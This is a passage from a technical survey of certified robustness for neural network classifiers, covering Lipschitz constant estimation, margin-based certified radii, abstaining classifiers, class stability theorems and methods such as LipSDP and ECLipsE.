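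In the earlier example of x² at a = 1 with ε = 1, a radius of 0.1 gave only δ = 0.1 because the ball was too small. On a ball of radius R the Lipschitz constant is 2 + 2R, and solving 1/(2 + 2R) = R gives δ = R ≈ 0.366. The largest δ that works at this point is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, so a better choice of radius recovers most of the loss.

Local bounds are well suited to classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant depends on the transitions, but most inputs lie in the flat regions. In their experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which allows a δ up to eight times larger if the ball on which the local bound holds is large enough.

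The gain can be smaller. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact Lipschitz constants for small networks. For one network, the constant was 4.23 on the whole input space and 3.32 when every coordinate was between −0.1 and 0.1. For ε = 0.1, the smaller constant raises δ from about 0.024 to about 0.030. The larger δ applies only to inputs at least 0.030 from the edge of this box, since inputs nearer the edge could be perturbed out of the box. Restricting the inputs also cut the computation time from six minutes to about five seconds.

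For deep networks, a local bound may improve by many orders of magnitude as the region shrinks. In one experiment, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a method for proving upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants, starts from a simple bound of 3.07·10¹⁰ for the entire region, which would give a δ of about 3·10⁻¹² for ε = 0.1. On small enough regions, the method's bounds come close to the slope at the centre, which is a lower limit for any valid bound. Much of this improvement probably comes from the method's better accuracy on small regions, because the true constant for the entire region may be far smaller than 3.07·10¹⁰. On large regions, the local bound is close to the global one and may not justify the extra computation.

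### Estimating the modulus from samples

Each of these formulas needs an upper bound on ω. For a trained network, proving a good bound takes the methods covered later under Lipschitz constants. Dölz and colleagues instead estimate ω from examples of inputs and their outputs. Their method needs no access to the inside of the model, so a customer could apply it to a system that a supplier keeps secret.

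For N sampled inputs and their outputs, the discrete modulus of continuity ω_N(t) is the largest distance between the outputs of any two inputs at most t apart. A program can compute it by starting with a list of distances t and storing a 0 for each. For every pair of samples, it calculates the distance r between the inputs and the distance s between the outputs. Then, for each t on the list that is at least r, it replaces the stored number with s if s is larger. After the last pair, the stored numbers are the values of ω_N at the listed distances.

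The number of pairs grows with the square of N. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has nearly 2.5 billion pairs. For large collections, Dölz and colleagues therefore shuffle the samples, divide them into batches and compare only samples in the same batch. Dividing MNIST into batches of 1,000 leaves about 35 million pairs, or 1.4 per cent of the total.

The discrete modulus cannot exceed the true one, because all its values come from actual pairs of inputs. Adding samples adds pairs, which can only raise ω_N towards ω. But an estimate of ω that is too low gives a δ that is too high. Suppose someone samples √x at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. No two samples are closer than 0.25, so ω_N(t) is 0 for every t below 0.25. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.24 therefore seems safe. The true δ is 0.01, and moving from 0 to 0.24 changes the output by about 0.49.

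Two sampled inputs disprove a proposed δ if they are within δ of each other but their outputs are more than ε apart.

### How quickly the estimate converges

Dölz and colleagues prove that the error becomes small when the samples are dense enough. Suppose that every point of the domain is within r/2 of a sample, and that r is at most t. Then

0 ≤ ω(t) − ω_N(t) ≤ 3ω(r).

The proof starts with two arbitrary points at most t − r apart. Each has a sample within r/2, so the two samples are at most t apart and their outputs differ by at most ω_N(t). Moving from either point to its sample changes the output by at most ω(r). Hence ω(t − r) ≤ ω_N(t) + 2ω(r). On a convex domain, ω(t) ≤ ω(t − r) + ω(r), so ω(t) ≤ ω_N(t) + 3ω(r).

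The error bound depends on ω, the function that the samples are used to estimate. For a continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, ω(r) tends to 0 with r, so the estimate converges. Bounding the error at a given r requires a separate upper bound on ω(r), such as one from a proved Lipschitz constant. Guarantees from grids of test points combine the sampled values with such a bound.

The density condition also cannot be met in practice for images. Having a sample within 0.1 of every possible 28-by-28 image in the maximum norm would require 5⁷⁸⁴ samples, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

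Random sampling has the same problem. Dölz and Multerer show that, for independent random samples and a continuous ω, the discrete modulus converges to the true one with probability 1, provided that the samples have some chance of falling in every neighbourhood of the domain. Photographs don't meet this condition, because most of the box of possible pixel values looks like television static. A growing collection of photographs therefore gives at best the modulus on photographs, and an image altered by an attacker need not be one that a camera would record.

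The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among the sampled pairs is an estimate of L. Dölz and Multerer prove that such estimates converge as the samples become denser, under a continuity condition on ω(t)/t. The 2026 paper adds an error bound, but it is uninformative for the Lipschitz constant itself. The estimate lies between 0 and L, so its error is already at most L. The bound includes the term 4ω(r)/q, where q is the smallest distance between two samples. On a convex domain, q can't exceed r, so this term is at least 4ω(r)/r, which tends to 4L as r shrinks. The error bound does tend to 0 in the paper's own example, which uses the function t^α and a weaker Hölder exponent.

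Other sampling methods have the same bias. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, measure how steep a network is at individual points and concentrate the samples where they find steep slopes. They state that their algorithms always return a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For one network too large for an exact calculation in the time allowed, a method that proves upper bounds gave a value at least 356 per cent above their estimate. The true constant lies between the two, but only the upper bound gives a guaranteed δ.

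Weng and colleagues try to correct for the bias with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, which they use to estimate the steepest slope from the sampled ones. Zhou and colleagues, citing failures on small networks, say the resulting CLEVER score can still be based on a Lipschitz constant that is far too small.

### Results on house prices, digits and photographs

Dölz and colleagues first tested their method on a network with a single linear layer, trained to predict house prices from the California housing data. The exact Lipschitz constant of such a network is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The estimate from samples was 1.11, and the exact value was 1.12. Over 100 random starting points for training, the error never exceeded about 0.011. This is an easy case because a linear function's steepness in any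 given direction is the same everywhere, so two samples that differ in roughly the right direction are enough to estimate the constant well.

For ReLU networks the exact constant was unknown, so the researchers compared their estimate with two upper bounds. One is the product of the individual layers' constants, which is usually loose. The other comes from ECLipsE, a 2024 method for computing tighter bounds. The table gives results for five of the nine networks.

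| Layers and neurons per layer | Product of layer constants | ECLipsE | Largest ratio among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3 layers of 200 | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5 layers of 50 | 1,530 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| 5 layers of 200 | 38,800 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 20 layers of 50 | 1.04·10¹² | 0.057 | 0.00000013 |

For four of the nine networks, including three in the table, the ECLipsE value is lower than the ratio found among the samples. An upper bound can't be lower than a ratio that two inputs attain, so if the sample calculations are right, these four values are not upper bounds, and a δ computed from them may be too large. A few seconds of sampling can expose a faulty guarantee. For someone checking a claimed guarantee, this is more useful than the closeness of the two estimates, which Dölz and colleagues present as a success for their method. For the first network,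 the remaining evidence puts L between 5.22 and 134, so the guaranteed δ for ε = 0.1 is only 0.1/134, or about 0.0007.

The discrete modulus can also be computed from the data alone, using the correct answers as outputs. Dölz and colleagues use this as a baseline for how much a network's outputs should vary. To score how closely the network's modulus curve matches the data's, they divide the total difference between the curves by the total of the data's curve and subtract the result from 1. On the housing data, the three-layer networks scored between 0.05 and 0.15 before training and between 0.69 and 0.74 afterwards.

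The scores for the deeper networks are harder to trust. The 20-layer networks learned almost nothing and gave nearly constant outputs, so their scores should be close to 0. The paper instead lists scores from −0.58 to −1.29 for them, and scores close to 0 for the five-layer networks that had memorised their training data. The two groups may be swapped in the table.

In classification, the data's modulus limits how large δ can be. Dölz and colleagues represent each correct class by a list with a 1 in the position of that class and 0 elsewhere, so the lists for different classes are √2 apart in the Euclidean norm. Let t′ be the smallest distance between two samples of different classes. The data's modulus is 0 below t′ and √2 from t′ onward. A network that reproduces these lists exactly must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least √2/t′, and for any ε below √2 its δ must be smaller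 than t′. A training method can avoid this limit only by giving up some accuracy on the samples.

The batch method noticeably underestimated L on MNIST. For a three-layer network, the estimate rose from 0.179 with batches of 10 to 0.242 when the program compared all the pictures. With ε = 0.1, δ would be about 0.56 for the first estimate and 0.41 for the second. Even the smaller δ is not guaranteed to work, because the estimate covers only pairs of pictures in the collection.

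For photographs, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and about 1.55 million pictures from the ImageNet collection. The longest run took a little over seven hours on a laptop. The estimate was 0.0077 with batches of 10 and 0.0106 with batches of either 100 or 1,000. The two equal values do not show that the estimate had settled. On MNIST, two of the batch sizes also gave the same estimate, 0.197, but comparing all the pairs gave a value 23 per cent higher. In the ImageNet experiment, batches of 1,000 cover less than 0.1 per cent of the pairs. Even the full set would probably contain few pairs that resemble an adversarial example and its original, because those are almost the same picture and the collection consists mostly of different photographs.

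## From continuous scores to discrete decisions

A Lipschitz constant limits how far the scores can move, but someone who uses a digit classifier sees only the reported digit. That digit either stays the same or becomes another digit, and a guarantee about it has to account for this.

### Why decisions must jump

The example of turning a 3 into an 8 in small steps showed that no single δ can keep the decision fixed around every input. Continuity is a weaker condition because δ may vary from input to input. But a decision function on the box of digit pictures still can't be continuous everywhere unless it always gives the same answer.

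To prove this, suppose that the decision function f is continuous everywhere on the box. Different digits are at least 1 apart as numbers, so with ε = 0.5 every picture has a δ > 0 within which f gives the same answer. Consider the straight line from a picture that f classifies as a 3 to one that it classifies as an 8. Let c be the point where the initial run of 3s ends. Within some δ of c, f gives only one answer, which must be 3 because the run reaches c. But then f also classifies the pictures just after c as 3s, so the run doesn't end at c. This contradiction means that f is discontinuous somewhere on the line.

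The same argument works on any domain that contains a path between every two of its points. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, state the result for connected domains, meaning those in one piece. They object to using the Lipschitz constant to measure a classifier's stability, because this constant is infinite for every classifier that gives more than one answer.

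Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming a gap between the classes. For example, a function that is 0 from −1 to −0.1 and 1 from 0.1 to 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.2 = 5 on this two-piece domain. But if we label the second class 1,000 instead of 1, the constant becomes 5,000, although the classification problem is the same. Liu and Hansen expect the gap to shrink as people collect more examples, which would make the constant grow without limit.

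An ε-δ condition that holds at every point must therefore be a condition on the scores. To guarantee that the decision stays the same, we need to know how much the scores can change before a different class has the highest score.

### The margin certificate

The decision at x changes only if another class's score equals or exceeds the score of the chosen class. The margin, the highest score minus the second highest, therefore determines the tolerance ε at x. The margin is large where the network separates the classes clearly and 0 where two classes tie for the highest score.

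Suppose the score function F has Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm. Let y be the class with the highest score at x, and let m > 0 be the margin there. Take any input x′ at distance r from x and any class j ≠ y.

1. Let v = F(x′) − F(x) be the list of changes in the scores. By the definition of L, ‖v‖ ≤ Lr.
2. The lead of class y over class j is at least m at x. Moving to x′ changes this lead by v_y − v_j.
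3. Since (v_y − v_j)² + (v_y + v_j)² = 2(v_y² + v_j²), the lead changes by at most √2·√(v_y² + v_j²), which is at most √2·‖v‖.
4. The lead at x′ is therefore at least m − √2·Lr, which is positive if r < m/(√2·L).

This holds for every class j, so y still has the highest score at x′. The decision cannot change within a distance of m/(√2·L), which is a certified radius. Brau and colleagues include this exact distance in their version of the theorem. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict inequality, which is safer because two scores can tie at exactly that distance.

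The √2 arises because two scores can move at once. The smallest change that closes a gap of m lowers the top score by m/2 and raises its rival by m/2, so its Euclidean length is √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. This gives a tolerance of ε = m/√2 and a certified radius of δ = ε/L. The length of the change is different in other norms.

| Norm | Smallest score change that closes a gap of m | Certified radius |
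|---|---|---|
| Sum | m | m/L |
| Euclidean | m/√2 | m/(√2·L) |
| Maximum | m/2 | m/(2L) |

These formulas require the same norm for inputs and scores. The constant L also depends on that norm, so the sum norm's formula doesn't necessarily give the largest radius.

For a margin of 2 and L = 20, the Euclidean radius is 2/(20√2), or about 0.071. On the digit pictures, with 256 grey levels per pixel, this radius allows a change of 18 levels in one pixel or of one level in each of 325 pixels. It doesn't allow brightening all 784 pixels by one level, which moves the picture by 28/255, or about 0.11.

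We can also calculate the margin needed for a given radius. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually test a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.141. With L = 1, the margin must be √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2.

### Large margins and small radii

Neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant L alone determines how robust a decision is. Multiplying all scores by 100 makes both 100 times larger but leaves every decision and certified radius unchanged. A designer can therefore make L as small as desired by rescaling the scores, without making any decision more stable.

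Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 photograph and two networks. The first is a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, with a margin of 10.2 at the photograph. Moving in the direction in which the margin falls fastest there reduces it to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. The second is 1-Lipschitz, with a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph. By the formula, its margin is 0.24 × √2, or about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

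The ResNet's margin falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, so the Lipschitz constant of its scores is at least 10.2/(0.07√2), or about 103. The decision boundary is at most 0.07 away for the ResNet, because the researchers found a point on it, and at least 0.24 away for the 1-Lipschitz network, so the actual difference could be larger than 0.17. For this photograph, the 1-Lipschitz network therefore meets the customary requirement of 0.141 and the ResNet does not, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

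A small L doesn't guarantee useful radii either. Brau and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz network can have margins so close to zero that its certificates are valid but useless, so it must also be trained to have large margins.

A certificate shows that a decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. If a network classifies an image of a 7 as a 1 with a margin of 2 and L = 20, it will also classify every input within a distance of 0.071 of that image as a 1. Certifying correctness would require the true label, which is not available when the network is in use. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

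Stability under large perturbations can be undesirable. Hein and Andriushchenko altered an image of a handwritten 1 to change the output of several classifiers. For one classifier, a change of Euclidean length 3.5 produced an image halfway between a 1 and an 8, which it labelled an 8. They consider the new label correct. A certificate that guaranteed the label 1 well beyond that distance would also have guaranteed some wrong labels.

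### Bounding the differences between scores

The proof of the margin certificate allows for the top score to fall while another rises. In many networks, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so bounding their difference directly gives a larger radius. Take a one-input classifier with scores F₁(x) = 11x and F₂(x) = 10x. At x = 1 the margin is 1, and the decision changes at x = 0, a distance of 1 away. The Lipschitz constant of the pair of scores is √(11² + 10²), or about 14.9, which gives a certified radius of 0.048. The difference F₁ − F₂ is x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and dividing the margin by this constant gives the exact distance of 1.

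Hein and Andriushchenko combine this idea with local constants. Let m_j be the lead of the top class y over class j at x, and let L_j(R) be the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_j on the ball of radius R around x. For scores with continuous slopes, they prove that the decision cannot change within a distance of

max over R > 0 of min{ m_j / L_j(R) for every j ≠ y, and R }.

Each fraction is a margin divided by a constant. There is no factor of √2 because L_j(R) already accounts for changes in both scores. As with other local bounds, the result is at most R.

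A class other than the one with the second-highest score can limit the certified radius. Suppose that at the center of a ball of radius 1, the top class leads one rival by 2 and another by 3, and that on this ball L_j is 4 for the first rival and 30 for the second. The decision can't change to the first rival within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5 from the center, or to the second within 3/30 = 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1.

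The local bound gives a larger radius than the global one when the score differences are flatter around x than elsewhere. For linear scores, which are equally steep everywhere, the two bounds are equal and exact. The roughly eightfold gain in Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments came from CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons. The gain was much smaller for handwritten digits with ordinary training, where the global radius averaged 0.69 times the local one.

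A certified radius can be far below the true distance to the decision boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko also tested two kernel classifiers, which compare a new picture with the training pictures. The first had an average certified radius of 0.058, and their attack had to change a picture by 1.91 on average to alter the classifier's answer. The second had a smaller average certified radius, 0.045, but the attack needed a larger average change, 3.12. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the small certified radii to a loose bound on the local constants. Ranking classifiers by certified radius may therefore reflect how tight the bounds are rather than how robust the classifiers are.

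A program has to compute a local Lipschitz constant for each new input, but it can compute a global one in advance. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson argue in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) that relying on global constants needn't reduce certified accuracy. They prove that if local constants certify a classifier's answers on a finite set of points, there is a classifier that gives the same answers on those points and whose global constant is enough to certify them.

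The proof constructs the second classifier. Two points with different answers, each stable within δ, must be more than 2δ apart, since otherwise their midpoint would have both answers. The new classifier gives every input the answer of the nearest point in the set. Its score is proportional to the distance from the resulting decision boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere.

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The construction depends on the chosen points, so it also doesn't show that the new classifier would do well on other inputs. Leino and colleagues trained networks to have a small global constant, but on CIFAR-10 their upper bound on that constant was still 15.8, while the steepest slopes they found near test pictures averaged 3.7. Better local bounds could therefore have increased the radii of these networks.

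### Classifiers that can abstain

Near a decision boundary, any certified radius must be small because the decision changes nearby. Leino and colleagues handle these inputs by letting the classifier abstain. They call a classifier globally robust at distance δ if, for any two inputs at most δ apart, it gives both the same class or abstains on at least one. This condition can hold across the whole domain, unlike a guarantee that the decision never changes.

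To build such a classifier, researchers add an extra score to a network whose Lipschitz constant L is known. In Brau and colleagues' version, the extra score at x is the second-highest class score plus √2·Lρ, where ρ is the radius to certify. The classifier abstains when the extra score is the highest, which happens when the margin is below √2·Lρ and so too small to certify ρ. When the classifier gives an answer at x, the original network gives the same answer everywhere within ρ of x.

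Setting ρ = δ/2 makes the classifier globally robust at distance δ. Suppose it answers at two inputs at most δ apart. Their midpoint is within δ/2 of both, so the original network gives the midpoint the same answer as each of them, and the two answers are therefore the same. For δ = 36/255 and L = 1, the extra score has to exceed the second-highest class score by only about 0.1.

If we count abstaining as another answer, the new decision function must still be discontinuous, and it jumps between a class and abstaining. A tiny change in the input can therefore make the classifier abstain, and an attacker could use this to disable a system that needs an answer.

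A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition, so we also need to know how often a classifier answers correctly. On CIFAR-10, one of Leino and colleagues' networks classified 77.0 per cent of test pictures correctly without the option to abstain. For 58.4 per cent of the pictures, its answer was both correct and certified to a radius of 36/255. At ρ = 36/255, the abstaining version would therefore withhold a correct answer for 18.6 per cent of the pictures. The network still classified 69.2 per cent correctly under attack, so the abstaining version would withhold an answer for at least 10.8 per cent of the pictures even though the attack failed to change the correct answer.

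The guarantee also depends on the program that computes the certificate. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference software for these networks. In one demonstration, the software certified a model on 98.42 per cent of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the program rounds them and may underestimate L, which makes the certified radius too large.

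### Measuring the stability of a whole classifier

Liu and Hansen propose a measure of a classifier's stability that doesn't use scores. For every input x, let h(x) be the distance to the nearest input that the classifier assigns to a different class. They define the classifier's class stability as the integral of h over the domain. Renaming the classes or rescaling the scores doesn't change this number.

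Liu and Hansen compare three functions on the interval from −1 to 1, each with values 1 and −1. The first is the sign function, which is −1 below 0 and 1 from 0 upwards. The distance h(x) from x to the inputs with a different value is |x|, so the class stability, which is the integral of h, is 1. The second function reverses the sign function's value at just −0.5 and 0.5, which puts many inputs much closer to one with a different value. Liu and Hansen give its class stability as 0.5, but integrating h gives 0.375. The third function reverses the sign function's value at every irrational number. Every input has inputs with the other value arbitrarily close to it, so the class stability is 0. The Lipschitz constant is infinite for all three functions.

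Class stability depends on where the boundary lies as well as on how often the answer changes. Moving the sign function's jump from 0 to −0.5 raises its class stability from 1 to 1.25, because most inputs are now further from the jump. If the correct boundary is at 0, this move also makes the function less accurate. High class stability doesn't protect every input, since inputs next to the jump remain as fragile as before.

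Liu and Hansen also define a version of class stability that ignores changes of answer on sets of zero volume, such as single points. All three functions then have a class stability of 1. This version makes less difference for networks with continuous scores, because if another class has strictly the highest score at some input, it also has the highest score at all inputs close enough to it.

Two theorems about whether stable networks exist rely on these definitions. Suppose f is the correct classification on a closed and bounded domain. For any distance r > 0, there is a network whose decision agrees with f at every input more than r from f's decision boundary. The network may have one sufficiently wide hidden layer, or many layers of limited width. For the digit pictures, with 784 inputs and 10 classes, layers of 796 neurons are enough in the second case.

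The proof starts from ideal scores, which are h(x) for the correct class at each input x and 0 for every other class. Liu and Hansen show that these scores are continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A standard theorem guarantees that some network has scores that differ from the ideal ones by less than r/2 everywhere. Where h(x) > r, the network's score for the correct class is above r/2 and all its other scores are below r/2, so its decision is correct.

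The network's decisions are then almost as stable as f allows. If h(x) > r, every input less than h(x) − r from x has the same correct class as x and is more than r from the boundary, so the network gives the same answer at all of them. This argument doesn't use the network's Lipschitz constant, which may be large because a network can stay close to the ideal scores and still be very steep over short distances.

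The other theorem covers the whole domain and uses the version of class stability that ignores sets of zero volume. For any f whose regions have well-defined volumes, there is a network whose class stability is at most a chosen amount below that of f, and which gives wrong answers only on a region of arbitrarily small volume. The network can also be correct at any finite list of chosen inputs, as long as none lies on the boundary.

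Both theorems show that accurate and stable networks exist, so using continuous scores for a discrete task does not by itself make trained networks fragile. But neither theorem gives a way to find such a network. Liu and Hansen note that for some other problems, suitable networks provably exist but no algorithm can compute them beyond a certain accuracy. They add that training usually fits the scores to the class labels, not to the distances h(x), so it usually doesn't produce the ideal scores.

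The theorems also set no limit on the number of neurons. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) study how large a stable network must be. They define class stability as the average of h over inputs drawn from the data, so likely pictures count more than random static. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and p roughly the number of parameters. They consider classifiers that make noticeably fewer errors on the training data than any classifier of the same kind could make on new data. A classifier can do this by memorising wrong labels, for example.

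When d is large and p is at least n, they prove that the class stability of such a classifier is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(p/(nd)). With about as many parameters as training examples, this bound is proportional to 1/√d, which is small for pictures. To keep the bound from shrinking as d grows, the classifier needs about nd parameters. For 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. The number needed could differ from this, because the constant in the theorem is unspecified and the relevant d may be smaller if the pictures vary in fewer than 784 independent ways.

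The result assumes that the data are spread out in a particular way, as points on a high-dimensional sphere are, and that the family of classifiers is finite. It doesn't require continuous scores, so it also covers networks that round their internal values. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that wider networks had higher class stability and test accuracy. The theorem gives only an upper limit on stability, so a network with nd parameters can still be unstable.

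## Finding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

A margin certificate divides the margin by L, or by the Lipschitz constant of a score difference, and ordinary training computes neither constant. An estimate below the true constant may give a δ that is too large, so a guarantee requires a proved upper bound. It is hard to find a bound small enough to give a useful δ.

### Multiplying the constants of the layers

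A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the second L₂, an input change of size t becomes at most L₁t after the first layer and L₂L₁t after the second. Luo and colleagues prove in general that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of the composed functions.

A standard layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed list of numbers b (the biases) and applies an activation function such as ReLU to every entry. We can find the layer's Lipschitz constant in three steps by comparing its outputs for two inputs x and x′.

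1. The biases cancel, because (Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′). The length of this difference is at most ‖W‖·‖x − x′‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W.
2. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it can't increase the distance in any coordinate.
3. The layer's constant is therefore at most ‖W‖, and the constant of a network with n layers is at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖.

Szegedy and colleagues applied this bound to deep image classifiers in 2013, in the paper where they coined the term "adversarial examples". Brau and colleagues report that the resulting bounds were very large, which would explain how two nearly identical images can get very different scores. This explanation is incomplete, because an upper bound can be large even when the true constant is small.

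Other activation functions contribute their own constants to the product. Earlier work gave a constant of 1 for both the sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) and softmax, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4 and 1/2. Using 1 for the sigmoid still gives a valid bound, but with ten sigmoid layers that bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million, times larger than the one using 1/4.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) bounds the difference between two classes' scores directly. The method multiplies the spectral norms of all layers but the last by the Euclidean length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. A program computes these numbers once for each pair of classes and can then certify any input with a few multiplications and comparisons.

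### Why the product is loose

Consider a network with two inputs, two layers and a ReLU between them. The first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, so its matrix is diag(10, 0.1). The second layer has the matrix diag(0.1, 10). The network's outputs are

0.1 × ReLU(10x₁) = ReLU(x₁) and 10 × ReLU(0.1x₂) = ReLU(x₂),

so its true constant is 1. Both matrices have spectral norm 10, and the product is 100. For ε = 0.1, the product gives δ = 0.001, a hundredth of the correct 0.1. The product of two norms is exact only if the direction that the first layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the second layer stretches most. Here the layers stretch different coordinates.

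Inactive ReLU neurons can also make the product of the matrix norms larger than the Lipschitz constant. The network F(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are a column and a row, each with entries 1 and −1 and norm √2, so the product is 2. The Lipschitz constant would be 2 if both neurons could be active at once, but one of them always outputs 0.

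These excess factors multiply in a deep network, which is why the product reached about 10¹² for the 20-layer house-price networks even though their outputs hardly varied.

### Semidefinite programming

The hardness results for ReLU networks imply that no efficient method can remove all of this excess unless P = NP. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) had already proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. They also gave two upper bounds. AutoLip works for any function that automatic differentiation software can handle, and SeqLip refines it for plain layered networks, sometimes reducing the bound by a factor of 8. Both bounds were still extremely large for AlexNet, and Virmaux and Scaman left open whether its true constant is large too.

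LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, bounds all the layers together. Take two inputs of the network, and let Δx be the difference between them and Δy the difference between the outputs. For neuron i, let Δaᵢ be the change in the number that enters the ReLU and Δzᵢ the change in the number that leaves it. ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so Δzᵢ always lies between 0 and Δaᵢ, which means that

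Δzᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

The rest of the network is linear. To prove that L is an upper bound, it is enough to find a weight pᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − Σ pᵢΔzᵢ(Δaᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0

for all possible values of Δx and the Δzᵢ. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so the inequality implies ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. Its left side is a quadratic expression. Semidefinite programming is a kind of optimisation that can search for the weights that make such an expression non-negative with the smallest L.

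For the network with the two diagonal matrices, L = 1 works with p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 200. The left side then simplifies to

(Δx₁ − 0.1Δz₁)² + (Δx₂ − 10Δz₂)²,

which can't be negative. The method therefore proves the exact constant where the product was a hundred times too large.

But for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the method gives 2, the same as the product. The inequalities treat each neuron separately, so when Δx = 1, they allow Δz₁ = 1 and Δz₂ = −1 together, although no pair of inputs produces both.

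LipSDP puts the neurons of every layer into one large matrix, and the computation needed to solve the problem grows steeply with the matrix's size. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, uses the fact that each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours to replace the single large condition with a chain of small ones, one per layer. It carries a matrix forward from each layer to the next. Because it fixes a layer's weights before reaching later layers, its bound can be larger than LipSDP's. A quicker version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses an explicit formula at each layer and needs no optimisation.

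The theory guarantees an upper bound, but a program may fail to return one, as ECLipsE did for four of the nine house-price networks. Dölz and colleagues acknowledge these underestimates and note that the program used ECLipsE-Fast for all nine networks, but they don't identify the cause. If the theorem is right, the fault must be in the software, its numerical precision or the comparison. A user can guard against such failures by substituting the returned L and weights into the inequality and checking that it holds in exact arithmetic, which is much easier than finding the weights.

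### Neurons that stay active or inactive

A local bound can use the fact that many neurons don't switch on or off near a given input. For example, between x = 1 and x = 3, the first neuron of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is always active and the second always outputs 0, so we can replace the first with a linear function and delete the second. This gives the exact Lipschitz constant of 1.

For a general network, take a ball of radius R around an input a. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b receives the number w·a + b at the centre, and this number changes by at most ‖w‖R within the ball. The neuron stays active if w·a + b is above ‖w‖R and stays inactive if it is below −‖w‖R. Otherwise its state is undecided, and the bound must allow for any slope between 0 and 1. The program then calculates a range for every output of the first layer, uses these ranges to classify the neurons of the second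 layer, and repeats the process for each later layer.

If no neuron is undecided, the network is affine on the ball. The program can then compute the exact local constant by multiplying the remaining matrices and taking the spectral norm of the product. More neurons are undecided on larger balls, so local bounds there approach the global one.

The result also depends on how the program represents the ranges. Zhou and colleagues list boxes, zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat faces) and general polytopes in order of increasing accuracy and decreasing efficiency. Boxes are quick to compute, but they ignore relations between neurons, so the ranges can widen unnecessarily from layer to layer.

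### Tightness, time and size

Zhou and colleagues divide the available methods into those that scale to large networks without a guarantee and those that have a guarantee but don't scale. The product bound doesn't fit this division well because it has a guarantee and scales to large networks, though it may be loose.

The table compares running times. Tobler and colleagues calculated the product bound in exact fractions. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) repeated the calculation in floating-point arithmetic with a proven allowance for rounding error.

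| Calculation | Network | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, exact fractions (Tobler and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8 hidden layers, 1,536 neurons | 19 hours | Upper bound |
| Product, rounding tracked (Murray) | The same network | 19.5 seconds | Upper bound |
| ECLipsE (Dölz and colleagues) | House prices, 3 layers of 100 | 96 seconds | Too low |
| ECLipsE (Dölz and colleagues) | House prices, 20 layers of 200 | 17 seconds | Intended as an upper bound |
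| Ratios between samples (Dölz and colleagues) | All nine house-price networks | Under 9 seconds each | Lower bound |

The computers differed, so only large differences in running time are meaningful. Murray's calculation was thousands of times faster than the one using exact fractions, and the bounds agreed to within about 4 parts in 10¹¹ per layer.

The tightness of the product bound depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tobler and colleagues used the method of Leino and colleagues, which keeps the product small during training. For their handwritten-digit network, the product bound certified 95.74 per cent of test images at radius 0.3. Attacks changed the decision on about 2.5 per cent, so a perfect bound could have certified at most 1.72 percentage points more.

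The product bound left more room for improvement on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.141, it certified 46.1 per cent of the test images, and Murray's attacks changed the decision on at least 33.4 per cent. The remaining 20.5 per cent might be robust, but the global bound was too loose to prove it. The network's accuracy was only 57.7 per cent because the software of Tobler and colleagues supports only plain ReLU layers without biases.

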